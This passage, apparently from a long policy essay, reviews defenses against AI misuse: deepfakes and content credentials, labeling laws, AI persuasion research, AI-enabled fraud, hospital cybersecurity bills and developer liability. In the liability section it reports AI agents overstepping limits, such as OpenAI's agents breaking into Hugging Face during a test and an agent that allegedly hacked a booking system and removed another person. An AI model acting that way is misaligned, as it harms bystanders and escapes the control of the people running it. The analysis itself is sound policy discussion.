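Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. One candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retribution. Four of the other 39 cases were financial scams, which leaves 35 cases of political deception. For each deceptive case, they estimated that producing similar content without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

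People already made deceptive political media without AI. The News Literacy Project found that "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or selectively cut videos, appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content in misinformation about the 2024 American election. One Indian video omitted the word "not" from a politician's sentence, so he seemed to predict his opponent's victory.

Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that political misinformation stems mainly from polarization, distrust of the media and the decline of journalism's revenues, rather than from technology. Distributing a lie is harder than making one, and AI doesn't make distribution easier. They also think false stories mostly reach people who already agree with them and aren't inclined to check, so additional stories compete for the same partisan audience. They suspect this argument applies best to close, polarized races in which both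 parties already reach most voters.

Later research supports part of this. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) found that deceptive deepfakes were only a fraction of political deepfakes online, even during elections.

But the study's database can't include deepfakes that nobody recognized, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it may be missing many entries. The cost comparison is also weaker for many fakes than for one. A fake phone message in which President Biden seemed to ask people not to vote took 20 minutes and $1 to make, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. A voice actor at $300 would have been affordable too. But 1,000 messages for 1,000 local races would cost $300,000 with actors and $1,000 with AI.

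The technology has also advanced since 2024. By December 2025, AI videos were widespread on social media (The Star, *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready*, 2025). This makes it more important to know whether viewers can tell which videos are real, though it doesn't refute the argument about demand.

### Signed records of origin

Content credentials are the most ambitious attempt to help them. They follow a standard from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and they work like this:

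1. A camera or AI tool writes a record of how it made the file.
2. It adds a checksum, a short code computed from the content, which no longer matches if anyone changes the content.
3. It signs the record with a secret digital key.
4. Editing software that supports the standard adds a signed entry for each change.
5. A platform or viewer checks the signatures and recomputes the checksum. If everything matches, the viewer can see where the file came from.

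The signature makes the record hard to forge, but the record is easy to remove. In a test described in The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, the official download button for Sora, OpenAI's video generator, kept the credentials, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without them. When The Washington Post uploaded an AI video to eight large platforms, all eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was synthetic, in a description they had to open, according to the article's text in the AI Incident Database.

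Viewers can't tell whether a photo is genuine from its lack of credentials, because most genuine photos have never had any. Credentials are therefore better for verifying real photos than for exposing fakes. Propagandists have a reason to delete credentials, which newspapers would want to keep intact so that readers trust their pictures.

When the record is gone, a watermark, which is a pattern hidden in the image or sound itself, can point to a copy of the record in a secure registry. A third method, fingerprinting, compares a file with a database of known files, but a match is less certain. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft Research report from January 2026, examines all three. Its researchers modeled 60 combinations of the methods under realistic attacks, and only 20 gave high-confidence results, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication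 doesn't work reliably*. The researchers recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results.

An attacker can also use accurate credentials to discredit a genuine photo. Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026) describes an attacker making a trivial edit to such a photo with an AI tool, then attaching a valid record that AI was involved. The record is true, but people who see the label may dismiss the photo.

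So far, platforms have been the weakest part of the effort to label AI content. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, about a third. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that in a second test, from March 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images.

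Much of the trouble with labeling AI content is that companies don't read one another's markers. Instagram recognized some images from Meta's own AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed, and Pinterest picked up OpenAI's credentials but not Google's, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*. The companies could fix much of this ordinary problem of slow adoption, but people could still remove the markers on purpose.

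### Detection software and networks of accounts

Detection software looks for traces that AI leaves in a file, so it doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. Its makers have to keep updating it as the generators improve, and a forger with access to the detector can keep changing a fake until it passes.

When fakes are rare, even a good detector can flag more real videos than fake ones. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1% of 100,000 uploaded videos are fake, and that a detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the real videos. It flags 950 of the 1,000 fakes but also 1,980 of the 99,000 real videos, so about two thirds of the videos it flags are real. A platform could use such a detector to choose which videos its staff should examine, but it shouldn't present the result to viewers as fact.

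General chatbots are poor at recognizing AI-generated video. The Decoder reported that when somebody asked Grok about a video made with Sora, it declared the video authentic and attributed it to a nonexistent news program called "Sora News".

Platforms can also look at who is spreading content instead of the content itself. If 500 accounts opened in the same week, share a few devices and promote each other's posts within seconds, one person probably runs them all. Removing these accounts works against true but misleading posts as well as false ones, and it limits distribution, which Kapoor and Narayanan think is the bottleneck.

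AI makes some of these networks harder to find. Platforms used to catch many of them because the accounts posted the same text, but a language model can give each account its own style. Operators can also space out the posts and use separate devices, though that costs more. If a platform lowers its threshold for suspending accounts, it will suspend some real, well-organized activists. Platforms can also do little about conversations that have moved to private messaging services.

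### Labeling rules in force

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output as AI-generated in a form that machines can detect. People and organizations that use the AI have to disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest.

Most of these duties have applied since August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market by then had until December 2, 2026, to comply with the marking rule, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) introduces a voluntary code for companies. Signing it isn't conclusive proof of compliance, as Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content* explains.

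The rules have sensible exceptions. An obviously satirical or artistic work needs only a discreet notice. Text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The deepfake rule covers only content that resembles real people, places, objects or events and would look authentic.

China has also required visible labels and hidden markings since September 2025. Starting in January 2027, a 2025 California law prohibits large platforms from knowingly stripping records of origin, which would address the failure The Washington Post found.

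Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) points out that fraudsters are the people least likely to obey a disclosure rule. The marking duty partly solves this problem because it requires the provider to mark the output, whatever the user intends. But someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can often switch the marking off.

Labels also show how a picture was made, not whether it's true, so an accurate chart may have a label while a ten-year-old photo shared as new has none. European Law Blog's *Full Steam Ahead, But Towards What?* reports that in experiments, AI labels can make people believe accurate claims less. Labels can also make unlabeled content seem more truthful, an effect called implied authenticity. During recent school protests in France, people spread genuine footage of unrelated riots to blame particular ethnic groups. No AI label would have applied to that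 footage, and labels on other videos might have made it more convincing.

Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that are meant to produce intimate images of people without their consent, or that lack reasonable safeguards against doing so, as William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains. Labeling such an image wouldn't help, because it hurts the person in it even if everybody knows it's fake.

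### Training viewers without making them cynical

Media-literacy training teaches people to check a source, look for other reports and be wary of shocking headlines. "Prebunking" warns them about a trick before they meet it, for example by showing how a speaker uses fear or a false choice.

In a 2020 study, Andrew Guess and colleagues tested Facebook's tips for spotting false news. The tips improved people's ability to tell mainstream headlines from false ones by 26.5% in a representative American sample and by 17.5% among well-educated Indians online. They had no effect in a largely rural part of northern India. The improvement was still measurable several weeks later in the American sample, but not in the online Indian one.

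Prebunking has reached far more people, with smaller effects. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues reported on short videos that they ran as YouTube advertisements. Viewers who answered a test question within a day were about 5% better at recognizing a manipulation technique. In 2021 Rakoen Maertens and colleagues followed players of an online game that teaches the same skills. The benefit lasted at least three months when the researchers kept testing the players, but it faded within two months when they didn't. Such training probably needs regular repetition, as phishing training does.

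These studies predate today's video generators, so some of the advice may be outdated. Telling people to look for strange hands or blurred edges is already harmful if they conclude that a video without these flaws must be real. Advice about checking who published something should last longer.

The tips that Guess and colleagues tested slightly reduced people's belief in mainstream headlines, though they reduced belief in false ones more. Whether such tips help overall depends on how many of the stories people see are false. Suppose a warning makes someone reject 20 more of every 100 false stories they see, but also 5 more of every 100 true ones. If only 5 of every 100 stories are false, then for every 100 stories they see, they reject one more false story and almost five more true ones.

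The same distrust increases the liar's dividend, the advantage a politician gains by dismissing real evidence as fake. Counting fakes can't measure this advantage, because the politician only needs a fake to be possible. Kapoor and Narayanan call the liar's dividend a real danger but leave it out of their study.

In five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation gained more support than those who stayed silent or apologized. The tactic worked against written reports but mostly failed when people saw a video. They ran the experiments before convincing AI video was common, so video may now offer less protection against false denials.

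Content credentials can help verify footage if the journalist's camera signed it when she recorded it. Otherwise, reporters have to establish what happened by finding witnesses, comparing the scene with maps and obtaining the original file. People who trust those reporters don't have to examine the footage themselves.

However, journalists may take days to check a video, while a denial can spread in an hour. Their reporting also fails to persuade people who distrust the outlet, and those may be the people most likely to believe the lie. Local newspapers often have more trust but less money, so supporting them through subscriptions, donations or public funds defends against deception as well as benefiting democracy.

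### When the AI argues with one person

A chatbot can find out why a particular person disagrees and answer that objection, whereas a fake video is the same for everyone who sees it. The strongest evidence on this is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), released in June by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere. The paper compared AI with increasingly skilled people in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations.

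In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether it was a person or an AI, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

| Persuader | Extra movement toward the proposal, in points out of 100 |
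|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The human debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching let them practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place.

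The AI seems to have been more persuasive mainly because it wrote more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, persuasion was closely correlated with the number of checkable claims in a conversation. The accuracy of those claims mattered little, and participants could hardly tell whether a partner's claims were false.

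In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effect on attitudes didn't last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 responded. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither group had a detectable effect on a new donation.

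The study doesn't show that AI can swing an election. It measured agreement with policies, not votes, and a point on its scale isn't a percentage point of the vote. In an election, voters choose between candidates they already know, and they hear from both sides. The study also paid its participants about £12 an hour. A campaign that wanted 14 minutes with each of 100,000 voters would need about 23,000 hours of conversation. AI can supply its side of those conversations cheaply, but the campaign would still have to get 100,000 people to stay and talk. Paying them at the study's rate would cost about £280,000.

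That supports Kapoor and Narayanan's point about distribution, but the study undermines their claim that it's extremely hard to convince people who disagree. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. Their claim was about outright falsehoods, which may be harder to convince people of than policy arguments, but the participants' inability to spot false claims isn't reassuring.

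The distribution bottleneck may also be weaker for chatbots than for posts. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, including about politics, so a company that runs a popular one doesn't have to find an audience. It could influence people through the positions its model will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to the model. More competition between developers, which Narayanan and Kapoor favor, would limit that power.

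Downstream defenses look weak against this kind of persuasion. Labeling messages as AI-generated doesn't seem to help, since earlier research found that it didn't make them less persuasive. Messaging services can require proof that an account belongs to a real person, which would hinder a covert campaign but not a chatbot that people choose to use. They could also limit how fast an account sends text. The experiment suggests this would work, but it would annoy anyone who wants a quick and thorough answer.

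Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend less on audiences than on the people who build and deploy the AI. This complicates the argument that safety isn't a property of the model. In phishing, the model never sees the malicious link, but in these conversations it writes the false claims itself, so a developer can train it to make fewer. The models varied widely in accuracy. Training for accuracy still can't solve the whole problem, because an AI that raises money for Save the Children would use much the same words to raise money for a fake charity.

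### Impersonation and the second channel

Fraud succeeds if the victim believes the lie until the payment goes through, so the fact that persuasion fades over months offers no protection. Kapoor and Narayanan set scams aside in their deepfake study because a more sophisticated video could make a scam more convincing.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Those losses were about 4% of the $20.9 billion reported to its Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025.

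| Type of fraud, 2025 | AI-related losses | All losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3.0 billion | 1% |
| Technical support | $19 million | $2.1 billion | 1% |
| Romance and confidence | $19 million | $929 million | 2% |
| Government impersonation | $7 million | $798 million | 1% |

These figures are probably too low, because many victims don't realize AI was involved and many never complain to the FBI. They could also include some scams that merely promised an investment run by AI. The published tables give no AI figures for earlier years, so they can't show a trend. People over 60 filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but suffered 39% of the losses.

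In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier and asks an employee to send money. The 135 AI-related complaints of this kind averaged about $224,000. The best defense is to confirm the request through a second channel, by calling the person on a number the company already has. This works however good the fake is, because the employee doesn't have to judge the voice or the face.

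Employees need to check payment requests through a channel that the requester did not set up. In 2024 an employee at the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a suspicious message about a secret payment. A video call with his apparent finance chief and colleagues reassured him, and he sent about $25 million. The fraudsters had arranged the call and faked everyone else on it. Employees also skip the check when a supposed boss is in a hurry, so a company should require it for every large payment, including those the boss requests. Calling back can still fail, because a thief who has taken over somebody's phone number can answer the call.

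Families can use the same defense against a cloned voice by hanging up and calling the relative back, or by agreeing on a code word in advance. But a frightened grandparent may forget the code word, and scammers work hard to keep the victim on the line. The FBI recorded more than $5 million in losses to these "distress" scams in 2025.

Calling back would do little to prevent most of the reported losses. Around 70% of the AI-related total came from investment scams, in which the victim often has no real acquaintance to call. Fraudsters use AI to hold thousands of conversations at once and to make videos in which celebrities appear to endorse fake investments. A victim may talk to the same friendly "adviser" for weeks and see imaginary profits on a website.

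The defense then has to come from whoever handles the advertisement or the money. Platforms can check who is paying for an advertisement that uses a celebrity's face. Banks can delay a large first payment to a new recipient and ask what it's for, although honest customers will resent the wait, and scammers coach their victims on what to answer. The FBI's recovery team has a better chance of stopping a payment when the victim reports it quickly. About 74% of the AI-related losses involved cryptocurrency, which no bank can reverse once it is sent.

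The FBI also runs Operation Level Up, which targets cryptocurrency investment scams, and estimates that the operation has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to such scams in 2025 alone.

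## Who has to act and who pays

Banks, hospitals, DNA suppliers and volunteer programmers would carry out most of the defenses in Narayanan and Kapoor's program. Few of them make AI, and many have no money or staff to spare. They need governments that can write sensible rules, pay for some of the work and pass on warnings. Somebody also has to decide how much AI companies should contribute.

### Stronger institutions

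Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to employ more people who understand AI. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they mention a New York City chatbot, evidently released without enough testing, that told businesses to break the law. But they also warn governments against moving too slowly. People already ask chatbots about complicated tax and welfare rules, and if public agencies offer nothing better, private companies may take over basic government functions with less accountability.

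Congress has made a small start with four bills from November 2026, described in ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. One would have CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, run a pilot program to recruit specialists from universities, national laboratories and companies. Another would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including ones linked to AI. The board couldn't regulate anyone or assign liability, so companies may be more willing to cooperate with it, but others would have to act on its findings.

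Early warning depends on agencies working together. If one hospital discovers a new kind of attack, somebody has to collect the report, check it and send it to other hospitals in a form they can use.

Other proposals would help people harmed by AI in ways that don't involve an attack. Safety nets would support workers who lose their jobs to automation. Training in how to use AI would help people benefit from it, but according to the 2025 essay, companies will probably spend too little on this because the benefits go to everyone. The essay also proposes rules that would make AI companies negotiate with news publishers, who can't currently bargain as a group and have often ended up with exploitative deals.

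Under polycentric governance, which the essay also recommends, regulators would ideally compete with one another. A health regulator may notice a danger that a financial regulator misses, and a company can't escape all oversight by winning over one agency. But a company may choose the most lenient regulator if the law lets it. And if an incident involves a hospital, a bank and an AI developer, three agencies may each wait for another to act.

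### What it takes to protect hospitals

A ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims, disrupted American health care for months and exposed the data of 190 million people. *Senate passes healthcare cybersecurity bill after 190 million impacted by Change Healthcare* (Greig, 2026) reports on the main legislative response, the Health Care Cybersecurity and Resiliency Act. The act would pay for the kind of hospital defenses that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, though it isn't mainly about AI.

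In June 2026, Senator Bill Cassidy submitted a full text that assigns tasks to a long list of people (Congressional Record, 2026).

| Task | Who has to do it | What the June text provides |
|---|---|---|
| Set standards | Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | Rules on encryption, multi-factor authentication and testing, effective 36 months after enactment |
| Share warnings | HHS and CISA | A joint plan for major incidents within a year |
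| Fund the work | Congress and HHS | Grants of up to three years, with no amount in the grant section |
| Find staff | Hospitals, with help from HHS | Training and a plan to increase the number of specialists |
| Carry it out | Hospitals, clinics and some of their suppliers | Grants can pay for new staff, better systems and outside help |
| Check rural progress | Government Accountability Office | A study within three years |

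If the bill had become law at the end of 2026, hospitals would have had until the end of 2029 to meet the new standards. Open-weight models, by comparison, are only months behind the frontier.

The bill also doesn't fund the grants itself, so Congress would have to provide the money in a separate law. An earlier version, the Senate HELP Committee's *Health Care Cybersecurity and Resiliency Act of 2026* (2026), authorized "such sums as may be necessary" for the grants through 2030, but the grant section of the June text has no such authorization. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the Senate committee responsible for funding laws released seven bills for fiscal year 2027 in November, after the fiscal year had begun on October 1. Applicants also have to explain how they'll continue the work when the grant ends. A rural clinic that hires a security specialist with a three-year grant, for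 example, has to pay the salary itself in the fourth year.

Hospitals also depend on other companies, and even a well-run hospital can lose its patients' records through one of them. The American Hospital Association supports the bill but wants to know whether the rules will cover outside vendors. It points out that most reported breaches of health data came from hacks of organizations other than hospitals, including software suppliers.

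The Senate passed the bill unanimously on October 1, 2026. A version was among 17 bills at a House subcommittee hearing in September (Holland & Knight, 2026), but House leaders from both parties didn't respond when Greig asked about the bill. If the House doesn't act before the new Congress meets in January 2027, the bill will expire and supporters will have to start again.

A rival bill, the Health Infrastructure Security and Accountability Act, is more specific about money. It would provide $1.3 billion, including $800 million over two years for rural and urban safety-net hospitals, according to National Law Review's *Congressional Action on Health Care Cybersecurity*. Split equally among 5,000 hospitals, the $1.3 billion would be $260,000 each, perhaps enough to employ one security specialist for two years. The bill would also require annual audits and charge health care organizations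 a yearly fee.

### Why it's easier to give orders to AI companies

In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the United States has done so little on resilience because it requires many institutions to work together, and decades of new procedures and veto points (places where somebody can block a decision) have weakened the government's ability to coordinate them. A president can get around this problem by giving orders to a few AI companies, for example under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry.

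Veto points can make timely action much less likely. Suppose a measure needs six bodies to act, and each has an independent 80% chance of doing so on time. The chance that all six do is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If any one of the six could do the job alone, the chance would be 1 − 0.2⁶, or more than 99.9%. Polycentric governance therefore helps if each regulator can act alone, but hurts if each can only block the others. Narayanan and Kapoor's essays don't discuss this distinction much, though their proposal seems to depend on it.

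"AI as Normal Technology" rejects nonproliferation partly because governments couldn't enforce it, yet its own program relies on governments to do many things that it says the American government does badly. A critic can fairly ask why this program is better than nonproliferation if both are impractical.

One answer is that resilience can partly succeed. If 3,000 of 5,000 hospitals improve their security, patients at those 3,000 are safer, whereas a licensing system that misses one developer may fail to keep a capability scarce at all. Restriction beyond an emergency order also needs skilled officials. The government stopped access to two Anthropic models with one letter in June 2026, but it would need a large technical staff to test every new model, inspect data centers and decide which customers to trust. Some defenses also barely involve Congress, such as the fixes that DNA-screening companies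 released for AI-designed proteins.

These replies show that resilience is worth building, but not that a weak government can build it quickly enough to make restrictions unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that policymakers who don't invest in resilience may eventually have to take extraordinary measures that are more onerous and less effective. They prefer to repair the ordinary process of government, which would also help with future technologies, but they don't explain how.

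### What governments have paid for

Governments have found it easier to create duties than to spend money, at least for the measures below.

| Place | Measure | Who pays | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Health Care Cybersecurity and Resiliency Act | Partly taxpayers, with no amount in the June text's grant section | Passed the Senate in October 2026 |
| United States | Health Infrastructure Security and Accountability Act | Taxpayers ($1.3 billion), plus fees on health care organizations | Reintroduced in September 2026 |
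| United States | Screening of synthetic DNA | Mostly suppliers and their customers | Full force in October 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Research grants for protecting societal systems | Taxpayers (up to £4 million) | Awarded |
| European Union | Marking of AI output and incident reporting | Mostly AI companies | In force |

The British grants come to about six pence per person. The larger American hospital bill would cost nearly $4 per person, but Congress hasn't passed it. The two figures are also hard to compare, because the British money pays for research, while the American money would help pay for the defenses themselves.

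Spending on AI resilience also depends on broader budgets. Ramzanali (2025) says in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* that US federal spending on non-defense research fell by 10% in 2024, and that China announced a 10% increase the same week President Biden signed the budget. These figures cover all kinds of research, so they don't show how much either country spends on protecting itself from AI. But a government that cuts research overall will probably find it harder to hire the experts it needs.

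### Competition as a safeguard

Narayanan and Kapoor think competition protects society when an institution fails. "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) ranks those who can control AI, from governments at the top, through model developers and application makers, to the organizations and people who use it. Resilience usually means placing control as far down this list as possible. A hospital's bad decision then affects only its own patients, instead of every hospital, as a sole supplier's would.

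A hospital whose security tools used one of the Anthropic models that the government restricted in June 2026 would have lost access to that model for 18 days. If it also had a contract with another developer, it could have switched. An open-weight model on the hospital's own machines would have kept running whatever the government or the developer did, and patient data would not have had to leave the building.

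Critics reply that open-weight models also help attackers, who can download the same model and remove its safeguards. An open-weight model can also become a single point of failure. If thousands of hospitals download the same one, they all run a model with the same flaws, and the developer can't install a fix for them.

Open models may also bring in foreign suppliers, many of them Chinese. In April 2026, two House committee chairmen opened an investigation into whether Chinese-developed models in American products endanger critical infrastructure, data or computer security, according to ExecutiveGov.

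A hospital can have a backup model without open weights if several developers offer closed ones. Relying on closed models gives up some independence and privacy, but it lets developers watch for misuse and withdraw a dangerous model. Governments can therefore promote competition without accepting every open-weight release.

### Ordinary rules for the cloud

Competition between model developers won't remove a single point of failure if they all rent computers from the same company. Ramzanali, of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, divides the AI industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about two thirds of the cloud market. They also design chips, build models and invest in other AI companies. Ramzanali reports that cloud companies have prioritized the firms they invest in over other startups.

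He suggests three kinds of rules that governments already use for utilities and networks:

- Interoperability rules make it possible for customers to move their work between suppliers.
- Non-discrimination rules stop a supplier from favoring companies it owns or invests in.
- Structural separation stops a company from owning both the network and businesses that depend on it.

The precedent is the railroads, which had 90% of the coal market at the start of the 20th century. States and then Congress passed laws against price discrimination. Ramzanali finds the comparison useful for AI because lawmakers could see the problem without a theory about the distant future of railroads.

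These rules would do more about market power than about security. A startup with fair access to Amazon's data centers would still go down when they fail, though interoperability would make it easier to move elsewhere. A non-discrimination rule would also need a safety exception, or a cloud company might have to serve a customer it suspects of preparing an attack. For people who want closer control of AI, the advantage of utility rules is that the government would have only a few large suppliers to watch, unless it also broke them up.

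### Should the public pay?

The May 2026 essay presents resilience as having the advantage that it "does not impose costs on AI companies." This is also the most obvious objection to the approach, because a developer may sell a model that makes attacks cheaper and keep the revenue, while hospitals pay for better security and taxpayers pay for the grants.

Simons and colleagues describe a related worry, that talk of resilience makes a technology seem inevitable and leaves the people downstream to adjust to it. They note that technology companies have used the term in promotional materials and in arguments against regulation.

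The objection is stronger for new costs than for old ones. Hospitals had weak passwords before AI chatbots, so it's hard to see why AI companies should pay to replace them. But if a new model triples the number of urgent patches, its developer has caused some of the extra work. A company that doesn't pay for such harm also has less reason to prevent it, so who pays affects safety as well as fairness.

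### Making developers liable

By September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had a better answer to this objection. They argued that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that policymakers should make this clear. They also wanted standards for how AI companies organize and supervise their own work.

Responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face is fairly easy to assign. OpenAI built the agents, ran them in its own test and could have contained them, and no criminal used them to cause the harm. Phishing is harder because the user chooses to commit fraud. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against making model developers responsible for dangers they can't foresee in particular uses, so they would presumably hold the developer less responsible for phishing.

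Other cases fall in between. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. Several companies may share responsibility in such a case, including the model's maker and a cloud company.

Lawyers also disagree about how much a victim should have to prove. Suppose an agent causes $1 million in damage even though its developer took every reasonable precaution. Strict liability would make the developer pay anyway, while negligence would leave the victim with the loss because the developer wasn't careless. Strict liability answers the burden objection more fully, but it's also more likely to discourage useful products, which was one of Narayanan and Kapoor's worries about liability in 2025. Clear rules can help an industry,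 though, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that small drones spread quickly after the Federal Aviation Administration settled the rules in 2016.

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems*, finds a gap in this approach. If one company's agent passes a task to a second company's agent, which calls on a third, the law doesn't settle which company is responsible, and no person chose that combination of agents. She wants lawmakers to require records of what each agent passed to the next.

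Courts have begun to deal with chatbots too. A 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of talking to an AI companion, and his mother sued Google and the app's maker, Character Technologies. The judge let most of the claims go ahead and treated the app's design as a product for some of them. The case settled in January 2026, so it set no precedent (Observer, *A.I. Needs an Audit Trail. It Also Needs Someone to Own It*, 2026). Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026) reports that a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defense that users can check the answers for themselves.

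AI companies have resisted some of these rules. The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* describes their fight against a provision in California's SB 1047 that would have let the state sue a developer whose failure to take reasonable care led to death, injury or certain other harms. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

Even good liability law works badly for the largest disasters. If a company with assets of $50 billion causes $1 trillion in damage, its victims can recover at most 5% of their losses. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that ordinary damages are inadequate after a near miss, because the company could not have paid for the catastrophe it risked. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* responds to the agents' break-ins by proposing a new corporate crime. Criminal law can punish serious carelessness even when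 it does little damage and any civil award would be small.

Insurance could guarantee victims some money. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) compares compulsory insurance for AI companies to car insurance, which protects people whom a driver injures. Insurers can also charge careful companies less. But CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that insurers are becoming less willing to cover AI, and a legal duty to buy insurance doesn't help if nobody will sell it.

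Liability is also harder to apply to open-weight models. The victim of an anonymous attacker may never learn which model the attacker used, and the developer may be in another country. Liability for agents would therefore cover the incidents that alarmed people in 2026 much better than it would cover misuse of downloaded models.

### Levies and company assessments

Because liability pays only after harm occurs, hospitals need another source of money for prevention, and a levy on AI companies could provide it. The 2025 essay suggests taxing these companies to support journalism and the arts, which AI has harmed, and a government could fund hospital security in the same way. As a hypothetical example, a 1% levy on companies that together earn $100 billion a year would raise $1 billion, which is most of the amount in the larger hospital bill.

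Such a levy would charge a careful company as much as a careless one with the same revenue, and it would collect little from a developer that gives its models away. A government could charge less for models that pass safety tests, but it would need experts to run the tests. A combination of a levy and liability seems best, since the levy raises money in advance and liability gives companies a reason to be careful.

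To charge companies fairly, a government would need some idea of how each one affects society's resilience. Simons and colleagues try to measure this for companies that deploy AI agents, including ones that don't train their own models. They keep the three parts of the framework for countries, but change what each one measures:

- A company adds to vulnerability when its products spread widely, especially into critical infrastructure, because more people then depend on them.
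- It adds to coping capacity when it gives customers tools to notice a failure and help to recover from it.
- It adds to adaptive capacity when it limits risky uses, searches for weaknesses and shares what it learns.

They applied their indicators to Microsoft's public documents as an illustration. Using public documents makes the method easy to repeat, but they may not reflect how well a company's safeguards work. The indicators would also be hard to combine into one score, because a company that sells agents with excellent monitoring tools to 1,000 hospitals makes those hospitals both more dependent and better prepared. Still, a hospital could use such an assessment to choose between suppliers long before any government used it to set a tax.

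### The objection to "normal"

All these ways of sharing the cost assume that AI will spread and that society should prepare for it. Audrey Watters, a critic of educational technology, rejects this assumption in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026). She argues that calling AI normal makes it the latest step in a story of inevitable progress, which leaves people with nothing to decide, much as predictions of doom or abundance do. She asks how Narayanan and Kapoor got from "snake oil" to "normal", and whether AI started to work or people just got used to the deception. She draws on the historian David Noble to argue that we should look at who has power over a technology, since scientists and engineers tend to serve the interests of the companies and agencies that support them.

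This is partly unfair. In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. They also say that normal "doesn't mean mundane or predictable." But they want AI to spread, and the 2025 essay has more on how governments can remove obstacles to adoption than on when an institution should refuse it. In their May 2026 essay, they also describe dangerous capabilities as "inevitably" becoming widely available.

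A school that refuses to buy an AI tutor still needs defenses, because it can't stop criminals from using AI to attack its computers. The refusal may make the school safer, though, because an AI agent that it never installs can't leak its records.

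## Whether defenses can keep pace with capabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor's program depends on defenders being ready before attackers can widely obtain a dangerous capability. The adaptation window is the time between the first warning of such a capability and that point. If, six months after the first warning, criminals get a model that can break into hospital networks, but hospitals need a year to fix the weaknesses it exploits, patients will be at risk for at least six months, however good or well funded the fixes are.

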